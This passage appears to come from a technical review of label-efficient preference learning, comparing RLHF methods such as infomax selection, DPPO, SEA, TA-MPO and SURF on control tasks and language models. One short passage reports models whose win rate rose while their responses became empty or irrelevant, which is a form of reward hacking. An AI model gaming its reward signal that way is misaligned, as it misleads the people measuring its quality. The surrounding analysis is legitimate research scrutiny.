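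A separate head estimates the rewards used to train the policy. Training this head also updates the large network underneath, which stays frozen while the 100 differential networks train. Together, the extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters, so producing 100 estimates for every response adds little overhead.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The heads disagreed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would be nearly random. They disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would give the reward model useful information.

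However, they computed these examples with the initial reward model, before training it on any labels. At that stage the heads are random functions, so they disagree mainly about responses that the underlying network represents differently. The rule was picking dissimilar responses, which is useful but doesn't depend on what the reward model has learned. Some of infomax's benefit may come from avoiding near-duplicates. A much simpler rule could do that without an ensemble, but the paper does not test one.

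### The policy update and the affirmative nudge

After every 64 labels, the software updates first the reward model and then the policy. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy's weights $\theta$ change in the direction

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta D(\bar\theta, \theta).$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ wins, and $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from an anchor with weights $\bar\theta$. If we ignore $\epsilon$, a response with an 88% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.38, so the update makes it more likely. The software also processes each pair in reverse order, which gives the losing response −0.38. Two equally good responses both get zero.

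The anchor is a moving average of the policy's weights, whereas the usual KL penalty uses the fixed starting model. Because the anchor follows the policy, it slows each change without limiting how far the policy can eventually move.

The team calls the constant $\epsilon$ the affirmative nudge. It is a small positive number added to every signal. If $\epsilon$ were 0.02, the two signals above would become +0.40 and −0.36. With earlier online algorithms, the win rate rose and then collapsed, which the team calls "tanking". They could delay the collapse with a lower learning rate or go back to a policy saved before it, but both remedies gave worse results. Adding the nudge prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

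Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not explain why. In the textbook algorithm, it would make no difference on average, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over responses drawn from the policy. But when they sample responses for labelling, they draw each token only from the policy's five most likely tokens. For randomly drawn responses, the average then becomes $\nabla_\theta \log S$, where $S$ is the total probability of those five tokens, so the nudge raises $S$. The nudge may work because this offsets the negative signals, which otherwise push probability towards tokens that never appear in the sampled responses and that the reward model therefore never scores.

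The policy also learns from many pairs that only the reward model labels. For each labelled prompt, it trains on the pair that went to the labeller and on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted reward among the 16. It then takes another training step on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model's predictions.

The reward model seems to matter a lot. When the team trained the policy directly on labels, without a reward model, their best result was somewhat better than offline training but not competitive with their online algorithm. Likewise, ADPO's advantage seemed to come from pseudo-labels.

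### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At five minutes per comparison, that would save about 15,000 hours of labeling.

To find out what produced the saving, Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of the training loop, or arms:

| Arm | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent to the labeller | When the models learn |
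|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random responses | After all the labels have arrived |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest retraining | Two random responses | From scratch, every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The pair out of 120 with the most disagreement | After every 64 labels |

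The tenfold figure comes from comparing the information-directed arm with the offline arm, which differ in almost every respect. The offline policy learns from random pairs, without the nudge, and uses a reward model trained only on the starting model's responses. Any of these differences could account for part of the saving.

The periodic arm doesn't help explain the result at 20,000 labels, because it first retrains after 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels, and is the same as the offline arm until then. By 20,000 labels, the online arms have already updated their policy about 300 times.

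Only the comparison between the online and information-directed arms isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. The paper plots both curves but gives no number for the labels saved between them. It describes the improvement from information-directed exploration as large and concludes that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, similarly concludes that periodic and plain online training help but do not close the gap. Choosing pairs by uncertainty therefore seems to save more labels than online training alone, but the tenfold figure can't be used to estimate how many more.

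Even this comparison changes slightly more than the labels. The information-directed arm uses small multilayer networks as reward heads, while the online arm uses a single linear layer. This difference probably doesn't matter, because the team found that the multilayer heads did not improve the other arms. A bigger complication is that the policy trains on the same pair of responses that goes to the labeller, so choosing more contrasting responses may give the policy better training pairs even if the labels are no more informative.

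The team developed all four arms by trial and error, and the paper doesn't report how much effort went into each. Tuning also uses verdicts that don't appear in the label counts. In the offline arm, the software saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the best win rate on 1,000 test prompts. A run with 200,000 labels has about 3,125 updates, so it needs about 20 such tests, or 20,000 extra verdicts. These uncounted verdicts help the baseline, so they don't inflate the reported saving. But a company with human labellers would have to pay for the verdicts it used in tuning, and they could easily cost as much as the 20,000 labels in the headline result.

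Online training would also put labellers on a tighter schedule. They would have to finish each batch before the models could generate the next, and 20,000 labels take about 313 batches of 64. With 64 people working in parallel at five minutes per comparison, the labelling would take 26 hours. This is feasible, but all 64 would have to be available for every batch. With offline training, labellers can compare responses at any time and in any order.

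### The thousandfold projection

The paper's most striking claim is that its algorithm, with a million labels, would match offline RLHF with a billion. Nobody has run either experiment. The figure comes from fitting a curve to the win rates of each method,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

and extending both curves. Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ controls how quickly the win rate then approaches 100%. With $b = 0.1$, doubling the labels closes about 7% of the remaining distance.

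Rearranging the formula gives the number of labels needed for a given win rate:

$$n = a\,\big[2(1-w)\big]^{-1/b}.$$

When $b$ is small, the exponent $1/b$ is large, so a small change in win rate corresponds to a large change in the number of labels. With $b = 0.1$, raising the win rate from 0.75 to 0.76 takes $(0.25/0.24)^{10}$, or about 1.5, times as many labels. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 takes 2.9 times as many. The value 0.1 is illustrative, because the paper does not report the fitted values of $a$ or $b$.

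An error of one percentage point is quite possible with only 1,000 test prompts. If the labeller's preference probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the standard error of their average is about 0.9 percentage points. Some of this error cancels when both methods are tested on the same prompts, but the curves must also be accurate far beyond the range of the data.

The formula also shows what the projection assumes about the two methods. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ describe the information-directed curve and $a_0$ and $b_0$ the offline curve. Setting the two win rates equal gives a saving of

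$$G(n) = \frac{a_0}{n}\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0}$$

when the information-directed method has $n$ labels. If $b_1 = b_0$, the saving is the same at every $n$. It grows only if $b_1$ is larger, and its growth depends heavily on the ratio between the two. The next table assumes that the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels and extends it to a million.

| Ratio $b_1/b_0$ | Projected saving at a million labels |
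|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 500 times |
| 2.2 | About 1,100 times |
| 2.5 | About 3,500 times |

The published projection therefore implies a ratio of about 2.2. A modest error in either fitted exponent would change the saving from a thousandfold to a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold.

The offline curve has to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 used in the experiments. Both curves must also keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments, the win rates of all four rules seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. If the information-directed curve levelled off, the saving would stop growing. If the offline curve levelled off first, no number of offline labels would match the information-directed method, and the ratio would be meaningless.

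The Weekly Salt also treats the improvement measured in the simulator as the solid part of the paper and the wider scaling projection as less certain.

### One simulator for the labels and the scores

The labels and win rates in the 2026 experiments come from a single reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its developers trained it on real human feedback, but no people labelled comparisons or judged the finished policies in the experiments. The win rate therefore measures how well the policy has learned the reward model's preferences. If the reward model overrated long answers, more informative labels would teach the policy to write long answers sooner, and this would count as a gain in label efficiency.

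Oh and colleagues found language models whose win rate rose while their responses became empty or irrelevant, and they noticed because they also looked at response length and benchmark accuracy. Asghari and colleagues report neither, but they print some responses. One maths problem asks how far a person walked at 10 km/h if he would have covered 20 km more in the same time at 14 km/h. The offline policy made an algebra mistake and answered 33.33 km, while the information-directed policy gave the right answer, 50 km, in fewer steps. That is a real improvement, but it is one example, and Asghari and colleagues say that they chose their examples to be simple and extreme.

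This simulator is harder to learn from than the scripted teachers in most control experiments. It is much larger than the policy, so its preferences may be too complex for the reward model to reproduce exactly. Its answers are also random when two responses are close. The 200,000 prompts are varied, covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects.

But the randomness follows the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward heads also use, so the heads start with the right model of the labeller's mistakes. People can make mistakes for other reasons, such as tiredness or skimming a long answer. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the randomness of their own simulator mostly as disagreement among raters, but drawing every answer independently from one set of probabilities cannot represent lasting differences of taste between particular people.

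Other researchers can't rerun the 2026 experiment from the paper alone. Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. Their prompts come from an internal repository, and the paper leaves out settings such as the size of the nudge. It also mentions no repeated runs or margins of error, whereas the 2024 study averaged its results over five seeds. There seems to be no independent replication so far, although *AERO* (2026), which presents a later method that also applies ensemble disagreement to online RLHF, cites the paper.

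### A similar method on open models

The closest independent evidence is older. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the language model and an ensemble of reward heads together, and they released their code. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR, using up to 50,000 labels. A public 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The team ran every experiment with three seeds.

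Their method, SEA, has the current policy write 20 summaries of a post. It picks one of 20 reward heads at random and uses the summary that head scores highest as one side of the comparison. The other side is the summary for which the heads disagree most about whether it would beat the first. The pair therefore always includes a summary that might be the best, which infomax does not guarantee. After the first 1,000 labels, 30% of the policy's training pairs use pseudo-labels from the reward heads.

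SEA reached the same win rates as ordinary online DPO with one-fifth to one-half as many labels. This comparison is more useful for judging selection than DeepMind's tenfold figure, because the baseline also trains online and draws its pairs at random. The saving still includes the effect of pseudo-labels. In an ablation on the smallest model, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random, and adding pseudo-labels improved results further, so selection alone must have saved less than the full method.

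If choosing pairs also reduced the labels needed by a factor of two to five in DeepMind's experiment, the remaining factor of two to five would come from the other differences between the offline and information-directed arms. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different models, prompts and training algorithms, but it shows that selection could account for much less than the tenfold total saving.

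Liu and colleagues also compared SEA's selection rule with pure uncertainty and double Thompson sampling. SEA's rule produced the best finished policy, followed by pure uncertainty and then double Thompson sampling. During training, however, double Thompson sampling showed the labeller the best responses and pure uncertainty the worst. A company that pays contractors for labels cares about the finished policy, but one that collects them from its own users also has to keep those users satisfied during training.

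Double Thompson sampling beat infomax in 2024 with a fixed language model, but training the policy may reverse that order. Liu and colleagues point out that double Thompson sampling tends to pick two similarly good responses, which produce weak training signals for the policy. This doesn't matter when only the reward model learns. The weak signals make infomax a more sensible choice for Asghari and colleagues than the 2024 ranking would suggest, but they did not compare the two rules, since none of their four arms used double Thompson sampling.

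The SEA experiments also tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule of labelling the pairs with the largest reward gap. The rule clearly saved labels on the model with 1 billion parameters, but its advantage shrank as models grew, and at 6.9 billion it did almost exactly as well as choosing pairs at random. Oh and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from a similar rule on newer models. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, gave a small gain on the smallest model and none on the larger two. SEA did better than random pairs at all three sizes.

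The reward model that supplied most of these labels always chose the summary with the higher score, like the error-free scripted teacher in the control tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the smallest model with GPT-4o-mini as the labeller. The learning curves became noisier and the order of the older methods changed. The largest-gap rule improved quickly at first but ended below random pairs, while XPO ended above them. SEA again improved fastest and reached the highest win rate, although GPT-4o-mini also judged the results.

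## Algorithms tried on both control tasks and language models

Each experiment described so far took place in one domain. When a technique works on a walker and fails on a chatbot, the algorithm, the labeller and the measure of success have usually changed too, and any of them could explain the difference. Running the same algorithm in both domains removes some of this uncertainty.

At least four papers have tried an algorithm on both control tasks and language models. In the earliest, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) used their algorithm, DPPO, to train simulated robots from a few hundred human labels, then fine-tuned a language model with a version of it.

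### How DPPO learns from labels

An and colleagues doubted that a few hundred labels could produce an accurate reward model. On Hopper, they plotted a learned reward against the true one and found a poor match. DPPO therefore compares the policy's actions directly with the actions in labelled clips. For a clip $\sigma$ with states $s_0, \dots, s_k$ and recorded actions $a_0, \dots, a_k$, the distance between the policy and the clip is

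$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{t=0}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert_2.$$

This is the average gap between the motor command on record and the one the policy would choose in the same state. A good policy should be closer to the preferred clip than to the other one. Writing $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the two distances, DPPO maximises the score

$$s = \log \frac{\exp(-d_w)}{\exp(-d_w) + \exp(-\lambda d_l)} = \log \sigma(\lambda d_l - d_w).$$

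When $\lambda = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a negative distance in place of the reward. The score is contrastive, so training pulls the policy towards one clip and pushes it away from the other.

Setting the constant $\lambda$ below 1 discourages the policy from drifting away from both clips, which the plain version ($\lambda = 1$) fails to do. Suppose the policy drifts and the distances grow from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ in both cases. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the result falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

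A few hundred labelled pairs would cover only a small part of the recorded behaviour, so DPPO first trains a preference predictor, a small transformer, on the human labels. The predictor then labels pairs of clips from a much larger unlabelled set, and the policy trains on these pseudo-labels. Despite the paper's title, the predictor performs much of the function of a reward model, although it never has to divide the credit for a clip among the clip's steps.

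The smoothness regulariser improves the predictor without extra labels. Take a 100-step clip and a second clip that starts some 20 steps earlier or later in the same recording. The two are mostly the same footage, and a person could hardly choose between them, yet the unregularised predictor sometimes strongly preferred one. DPPO adds a penalty of

$$\nu\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P[\sigma \succ \sigma'] - 0.5)^2\big]$$

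over such overlapping pairs, where $\hat P$ is the predicted preference and $\nu$ sets the weight. In tests on a Hopper dataset, both $\lambda$ and the smoothness penalty were crucial to high performance.

### What DPPO achieved on simulated robots

In all the robot experiments, the algorithm learns offline from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour, and cannot try out new movements. An and colleagues used six locomotion datasets from the Gym tasks HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, two of a robotic hand manipulating a pen, and two of an arm working in a kitchen. They trained on 100 human labels for most of these datasets and 500 for two.

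The baselines fit a reward model called Preference Transformer to the same labels and train a policy with one of two standard offline algorithms, IQL or CQL. The table also gives scores for both algorithms trained with the true reward. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Tasks | DPPO | IQL, learned reward | CQL, learned reward | IQL, true reward | CQL, true reward |
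|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Kitchen | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 | 11.8 |

In all three groups, DPPO has the best average among the methods that learn from labels. About four-fifths of its lead over IQL with the learned reward on the Gym tasks comes from the two Hopper datasets. IQL is slightly ahead on two of the other four datasets.

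DPPO's large lead on the pen tasks probably has little to do with labels. IQL scored only 52.6 there even with the true reward, so a perfect reward model would have closed little of the gap to DPPO's 75.7. An and colleagues suspect that IQL and CQL struggle because the hand has 24 action dimensions, against 3 to 9 in the other tasks. If so, DPPO is better at turning preferences into a policy for the hand.

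The smoothness penalty looks more like a real label saving, because it can improve other methods too. Adding it to the reward model raised IQL's average from 48.0 to 51.8 on the pen tasks and from 44.1 to 49.4 on the kitchen tasks, close to DPPO's 51.0. The kitchen figure may be unreliable, since the paper prints identical scores and error margins for the two kitchen datasets. The penalty made little difference with CQL.

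An and colleagues varied the number of labels only on the two Hopper datasets. DPPO outperformed IQL with the learned reward at every label count, and with 200 labels on one dataset, IQL learned to stand still. These curves measure label efficiency, but only on the Gym robot where DPPO had its largest lead. An and colleagues don't estimate how many labels DPPO saves.

### The same methods with scripted labels

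An and colleagues then replaced the human labels with labels from a scripted teacher. DPPO and IQL scored about as well as before, but CQL did much worse, even though the scripted labels contain no errors.

The kitchen tasks show how human labels can contain extra information. A robot arm earns a sparse reward by completing sub-tasks such as opening the microwave. If two arms have completed equally many sub-tasks, human labelers are instructed to prefer the one working on another useful sub-task. A scripted teacher that only adds up rewards would miss this difference. An and colleagues don't test whether such cases explain CQL's drop, but they conclude that researchers should not treat human and scripted labels as interchangeable.

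*Video-Based Optimal Transport* found only a small average gap between human and scripted labels, but it tested its own method. DPPO's results suggest that the gap depends on the learning algorithm. If so, scripted labels can distort a comparison between two algorithms even if both would have learned well from human labels. In DPPO's results, scripted labels increased the difference between IQL and CQL but didn't change which was better on average.

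DPPO does not account for label noise. It also discards the predictor's confidence, so a predicted preference of 51% produces the same pseudo-label as one of 99%. An and colleagues mention both limitations. These limitations could matter more for text, where many pairs have no clear winner.

### DPPO on a language model

The language experiment is preliminary, as An and colleagues say. They fine-tuned a pretrained OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. For the preference predictor, they trained a 350-million-parameter OPT model on about 161,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each prompt, the current policy wrote two responses, the predictor picked the better one, and the policy trained on the contrastive score. They dropped $\lambda$ and used the usual KL penalty in its place.

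The baseline was PPO with the same predictor. For each of the two methods, three crowd workers judged whether the fine-tuned or the original model's response to each of 300 prompts was more helpful, and the majority decided.

| Measure | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human-evaluated win rate | 0.667 | 0.697 |
| Average predicted reward | 4.335 | 4.515 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0091 | 0.0083 |

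A win rate of 0.697 means about 209 wins in 300, against 200 for PPO. If the two sets of verdicts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points, which is more than the difference. DPPO also earned higher rewards, but they come from the predictor used to train both models. These results suggest that DPPO did about as well as PPO.

This run compares final quality at one label count. Both methods used the same predictor, trained on all the labels, so the result can't show whether DPPO would need fewer labels than PPO. It also may not test the smoothness penalty, because the description of the language run doesn't mention it. Half a response and a slightly longer piece of the same response aren't obviously comparable to two overlapping clips, because the extra words can change the meaning.

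There is also a gap in the method's description. Motor commands are lists of real numbers, so computing the distance between two of them is simple. Tokens are entries in a vocabulary, and their index numbers are arbitrary. An and colleagues keep the contrastive score in their formula for language models but never say which distance replaces the one between motor commands. A natural choice would be the negative log-probability of the response, which turns the score into

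$$\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

This is the DPO objective with $\beta = 1$ and without the reference model. If the team did something similar, the language version of DPPO was closer to online DPO than to the robot algorithm.

### Other methods tested in both domains

Three more papers each tested one method on both control tasks and language models. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated robot to design a training objective for language models. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty to SAIL, an online relative of DPO. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) introduced Ada-Pref, a loss for training reward models.

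| Method | Control tasks | Language models | Did the study measure label efficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | Ten recorded datasets | OPT-1.3B | On two Hopper datasets, but not on text |
| TA-MPO | An ant that must spare one leg | Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B | Not in the main results |
| SAIL-RevKL | Door Open, two Walker tasks, Cheetah | Qwen 0.5B, Phi-3 3.8B, Llama-3 8B | Not in the main results |
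| Ada-Pref | HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper | Text generation | Its control tests track return by training step and preference accuracy |

All four methods change how the model learns from a label but not which comparisons people label, so these papers cannot settle whether active selection transfers to language models. They do provide evidence on whether a ranking of methods on control tasks holds for language models.

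Alfano and colleagues made their control task resemble fine-tuning by taking an ant robot that could already walk and training it to stop using one of its four legs. The training data were 1,280 pairs of recordings labelled by a scripted teacher. There were four versions of the data: one clean, one with 10% of the labels flipped, one with 30% flipped, and one with a less helpful mix of good and bad behaviour. They ran 25 agents per setting.

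The experiments on the ant control task compared eight existing objectives. Four of these also appear in the language-model experiments: DPO and three relatives that need no reference model (SimPO, CPO and ORPO). The score for each fine-tuned language model was its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by a Llama model.

| Setting | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Ant, clean labels | SimPO, DPO, CPO, ORPO |
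| Ant, mixed quality | SimPO, DPO, ORPO, CPO |
| Ant, 10% flipped | DPO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO |
| Ant, 30% flipped | CPO, ORPO, DPO, SimPO |
| Gemma, first dataset | SimPO, DPO, CPO, ORPO |
| Gemma, second dataset | DPO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO |
| Mistral, first dataset | DPO, CPO, SimPO, ORPO |

Two of the three language rankings exactly match a ranking from the ant task. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the ant task produced four different rankings and nobody could have known beforehand which one would apply. Several of the differences between algorithms on text are also within the margin of error. Adjusting the judge's scores for response length puts DPO first in all three language settings and removes the match with the clean ant data.

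The team then searched for better objectives automatically. In each round, they trained 256 ants with slightly different objectives and moved towards the objectives that produced the most true reward. With 30% of the labels flipped, the best objective from the search scored 3,417, compared with 2,049 for the best existing method, plain imitation of the preferred recordings. But the most flexible of these objectives performed poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect that these objectives had overfitted to the ant task, where the recordings cover most of what the robot can do, whereas a preference dataset covers only a tiny part of what a language model can write.

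A more useful general lesson from the ant task was that the successful objectives kept raising the preferred behaviour's probability even after it had overtaken the other's. Alfano and colleagues used this to design TA-MPO, which starts by imitating preferred responses and gradually shifts to comparing them with rejected ones. They tried three schedules for the weight on the comparison, where $t$ is the fraction of training completed. Higher scores are better in both domains.

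| Weight on the comparison | Ant, clean | Ant, 10% flipped | Gemma, first dataset | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^2$ | 3,625 | 3,443 | 27.8% | 36.6% |
| $t$ | 3,577 | 3,106 | 31.5% | 39.6% |
| $\sigma(20(t - 0.75))$, a late and sudden switch | 3,352 | 2,725 | 35.4% | 41.6% |

The broad idea behind TA-MPO carried over to language models, but the best schedule did not. The late switch was the worst schedule in all four ant settings and the best in all three language settings. With it, TA-MPO had a higher win rate on text than all four existing methods. A researcher who tuned the schedule on the ant would have picked $t^2$ and got the worst of the three results on text.

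Wu and colleagues found a more consistent benefit. SAIL is online, so its training data change as the model changes, which can make the objective badly behaved once the model has moved away from its starting weights. Their version, SAIL-RevKL, subtracts $\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ from the objective. This is the usual KL penalty with the two models swapped, so it penalizes the model for making the starting model's typical responses unlikely.

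On the four control tasks, SAIL-RevKL beat PEBBLE by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen SAIL-RevKL run would beat a randomly chosen PEBBLE run 60 to 66% of the time. SAIL-RevKL beat plain SAIL by 0.09 to 0.87 standard deviations.

In the language model experiments, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in each dataset. SAIL-RevKL had a higher win rate than SAIL and DPO in every setting. On UltraFeedback, for example, Llama-3 trained with SAIL-RevKL won 34% of comparisons, compared with 23% for SAIL and 22% for DPO. The result for Phi-3 is less clear, because the penalty doubled SAIL's win rate from 15% to 30% but also turned some ties into losses, and the average GPT-4 score fell slightly.

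The penalty therefore helped on both control tasks and language models, though not necessarily by the same amount. PEBBLE was tested only on control tasks and DPO only on language models, so the paper can't show whether a full ranking of the algorithms carries over. Wu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of labelled samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the penalised objective. Under assumptions that fit a model in which only the last layer is trainable, this bound grows only slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon$. But it is only an upper bound, and they have no equivalent for plain SAIL, so it doesn't show how many labels the penalty saves.

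*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* tunes its control experiments once for the policy with the highest return and once for the reward model that predicts preferences most accurately, because the same settings may not produce both.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, took a preference loss from earlier work on language models, but their algorithm does not qualify here because they tested it only on six control tasks and a grid world. On the control tasks, the algorithm generates its own comparisons from numerical rewards, so it needs no human labels. In the main grid-world test, each label is the majority vote of 500 simulated annotators. If each annotator has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99% of the time, so each label is far less noisy than one person's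 answer.

### A chatbot's training pipeline in a video game

Techniques can also move from language models to agents. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the training stages used for chatbots, which are pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from preferences, to an agent in the console game Bleeding Edge. The agent sees the screen and operates a controller. It has to cross an island and reach a specified one of three jump pads, which takes a good player about ten seconds.

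A transformer with 103 million parameters first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached a jump pad in 56% of attempts, whereas random exploration never did. Fine-tuning on 300 successful recordings raised this to 89%. An agent trained only on those 300 recordings reached a pad about 80% of the time.

Pretraining also helped the reward model. Jelley and colleagues built one version on the fine-tuned agent's internal representation of the game and another on random projections of the screen. A program labelled the comparisons, preferring first recordings that ended at the chosen pad and then shorter ones. The version built on the agent predicted held-out preferences more accurately at every number of comparisons tested, from about 50 to 500,000. It passed 90% accuracy with around 100 comparisons, which the team estimates a person could label in under an hour.

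This is one of the clearest measurements of label efficiency in either direction, but it has limits. Random projections are a weak baseline, and a reward network trained from scratch might have done better. The labels contain no errors and depend mostly on where the agent ends up. The comparisons are also correlated because the team formed every possible pair from a chosen set of recordings, and about 15 recordings are enough for 100 pairs. Gao and colleagues' pretrained language reward models needed about 2,000 labels to beat chance, so pretraining alone does not make 100 labels enough.

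Reward models trained on as few as 100 comparisons were good enough to teach the agent to reach the left pad reliably, though those trained on more data generally did better. After a day of training, the agent reached the right pad only about 40% of the time, because the fine-tuned agent almost never went there from starting points on the right-hand side. Only 1% of its successful trips to the right pad began on that side, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. The pretrained agent without fine-tuning learned the two sides more evenly, but its final success rate was lower.

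PEBBLE's exploration phase addresses a similar lack of variety in an untrained robot's behavior. Jelley and colleagues instead used the reward model to pick the best 20% of their existing recordings, then fine-tuned the agent on them before reinforcement learning. This required no new labels, sped up training for the left pad and let the agent learn the right pad with the same amount of training.

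## Other label-saving techniques and their language-model counterparts

Like Jelley and colleagues' pretrained reward model, several control techniques save labels without picking informative pairs, and most have a rough counterpart in language-model training.

Results on control tasks and language models are hard to compare because they often measure different things. A method that scores higher with the same labels is more label-efficient, but the score alone doesn't show how many more labels the baseline would need to match it. A method that reaches the same score with the same labels in less time saves only computing time.

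### Training a reward model on its own predictions

PEBBLE's robot stores far more behaviour than the teacher sees. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the rest through two additions to PEBBLE's reward learning.

One addition is pseudo-labelling, in which the software draws ten times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones at each labelling session. If the reward model gives one clip more than a 99% chance of winning (99.9% on some tasks), the software records that clip as the winner and trains on the result like a real label. The other addition, temporal cropping, cuts both clips in a pair to the same shorter length and keeps the original answer, on the assumption that a teacher would rarely change it.

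A pseudo-label by itself changes the reward model little, because the model already gives that answer a probability of 99%, so the label has a weight of only 0.01 in the gradient. But SURF takes the pseudo-label from the full clips and trains on cropped ones, for which the model's prediction may be less confident. On Walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and the combination did best.

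With 400 labels on Window Open, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE fell far short. Park and colleagues compare this with the 2,500 labels used in the original PEBBLE paper and conclude that PEBBLE needs about six times as many. That ratio is probably too high, because 2,500 was the smallest budget the PEBBLE team tried on Meta-World, and PEBBLE might have succeeded with fewer. There is still good evidence that SURF saves some labels. It beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels on all six manipulation tasks, and on Walker its advantage was largest with only 50 or 100 labels.

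The language experiment closest to SURF is Ji and colleagues' ADPO. Its advantage seemed to come from pseudo-labels, but the evidence is from a single benchmark. In DPO, the language model is also its own reward model, so ADPO does much the same as SURF when it trains on the model's confident predictions. SEA also uses pseudo-labels, but its reward heads label pairs for the policy, as in any RLHF with a reward model. None of the language experiments described so far retrains a separate reward model on its own confident predictions.

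Label noise would make SURF's version harder to use on text. In SURF's main experiments, an error-free scripted teacher labelled all the pairs, so a good reward model could become almost certain about most of them. A calibrated model that is right 75% of the time has an average confidence of 75%, and few of its predictions will exceed a 99% threshold. Lowering the threshold would admit more pairs, but on Walker a threshold of 95% already hurt performance. Cropping is also riskier for text because it may remove the sentence that made a response better.

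Park and colleagues took SURF's pseudo-labelling from computer vision, where it was already a standard way to save labels. Language researchers could have taken it from there too, so the similarity between SURF and ADPO doesn't show that one was based on the other.

### Exploration bonuses for robots

Active selection uses disagreement between reward models to choose among behaviours that the agent has already produced. RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added to PEBBLE, uses disagreement to change what the agent does. At each step, the agent receives

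$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \operatorname{mean}_i\, \hat r_i(s_t, a_t) + w_t \operatorname{sd}_i\, \hat r_i(s_t, a_t), \qquad w_t = w_0 (1-\rho)^t,$$

where $i$ runs over three reward models and sd is the standard deviation of their predictions. If they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.24, and with the team's starting weight of $w_0 = 0.05$ the bonus is 0.012. If all three predict 0.5, the bonus is zero. The robot therefore drifts towards behaviour that the labels haven't settled, and the teacher gets to see it in later sessions. The weight shrinks at rate $\rho$, so the agent explores less as training goes on.

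Liang and colleagues tested six Meta-World tasks with PEBBLE and a seventh, Button Press, with Preference PPO. They ran each method with a full budget of scripted labels and with half that budget, so a saving is unusually easy to see. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Full budget | Without RUNE, full | Without RUNE, half | With RUNE, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
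| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 46% | 35% | 51% |

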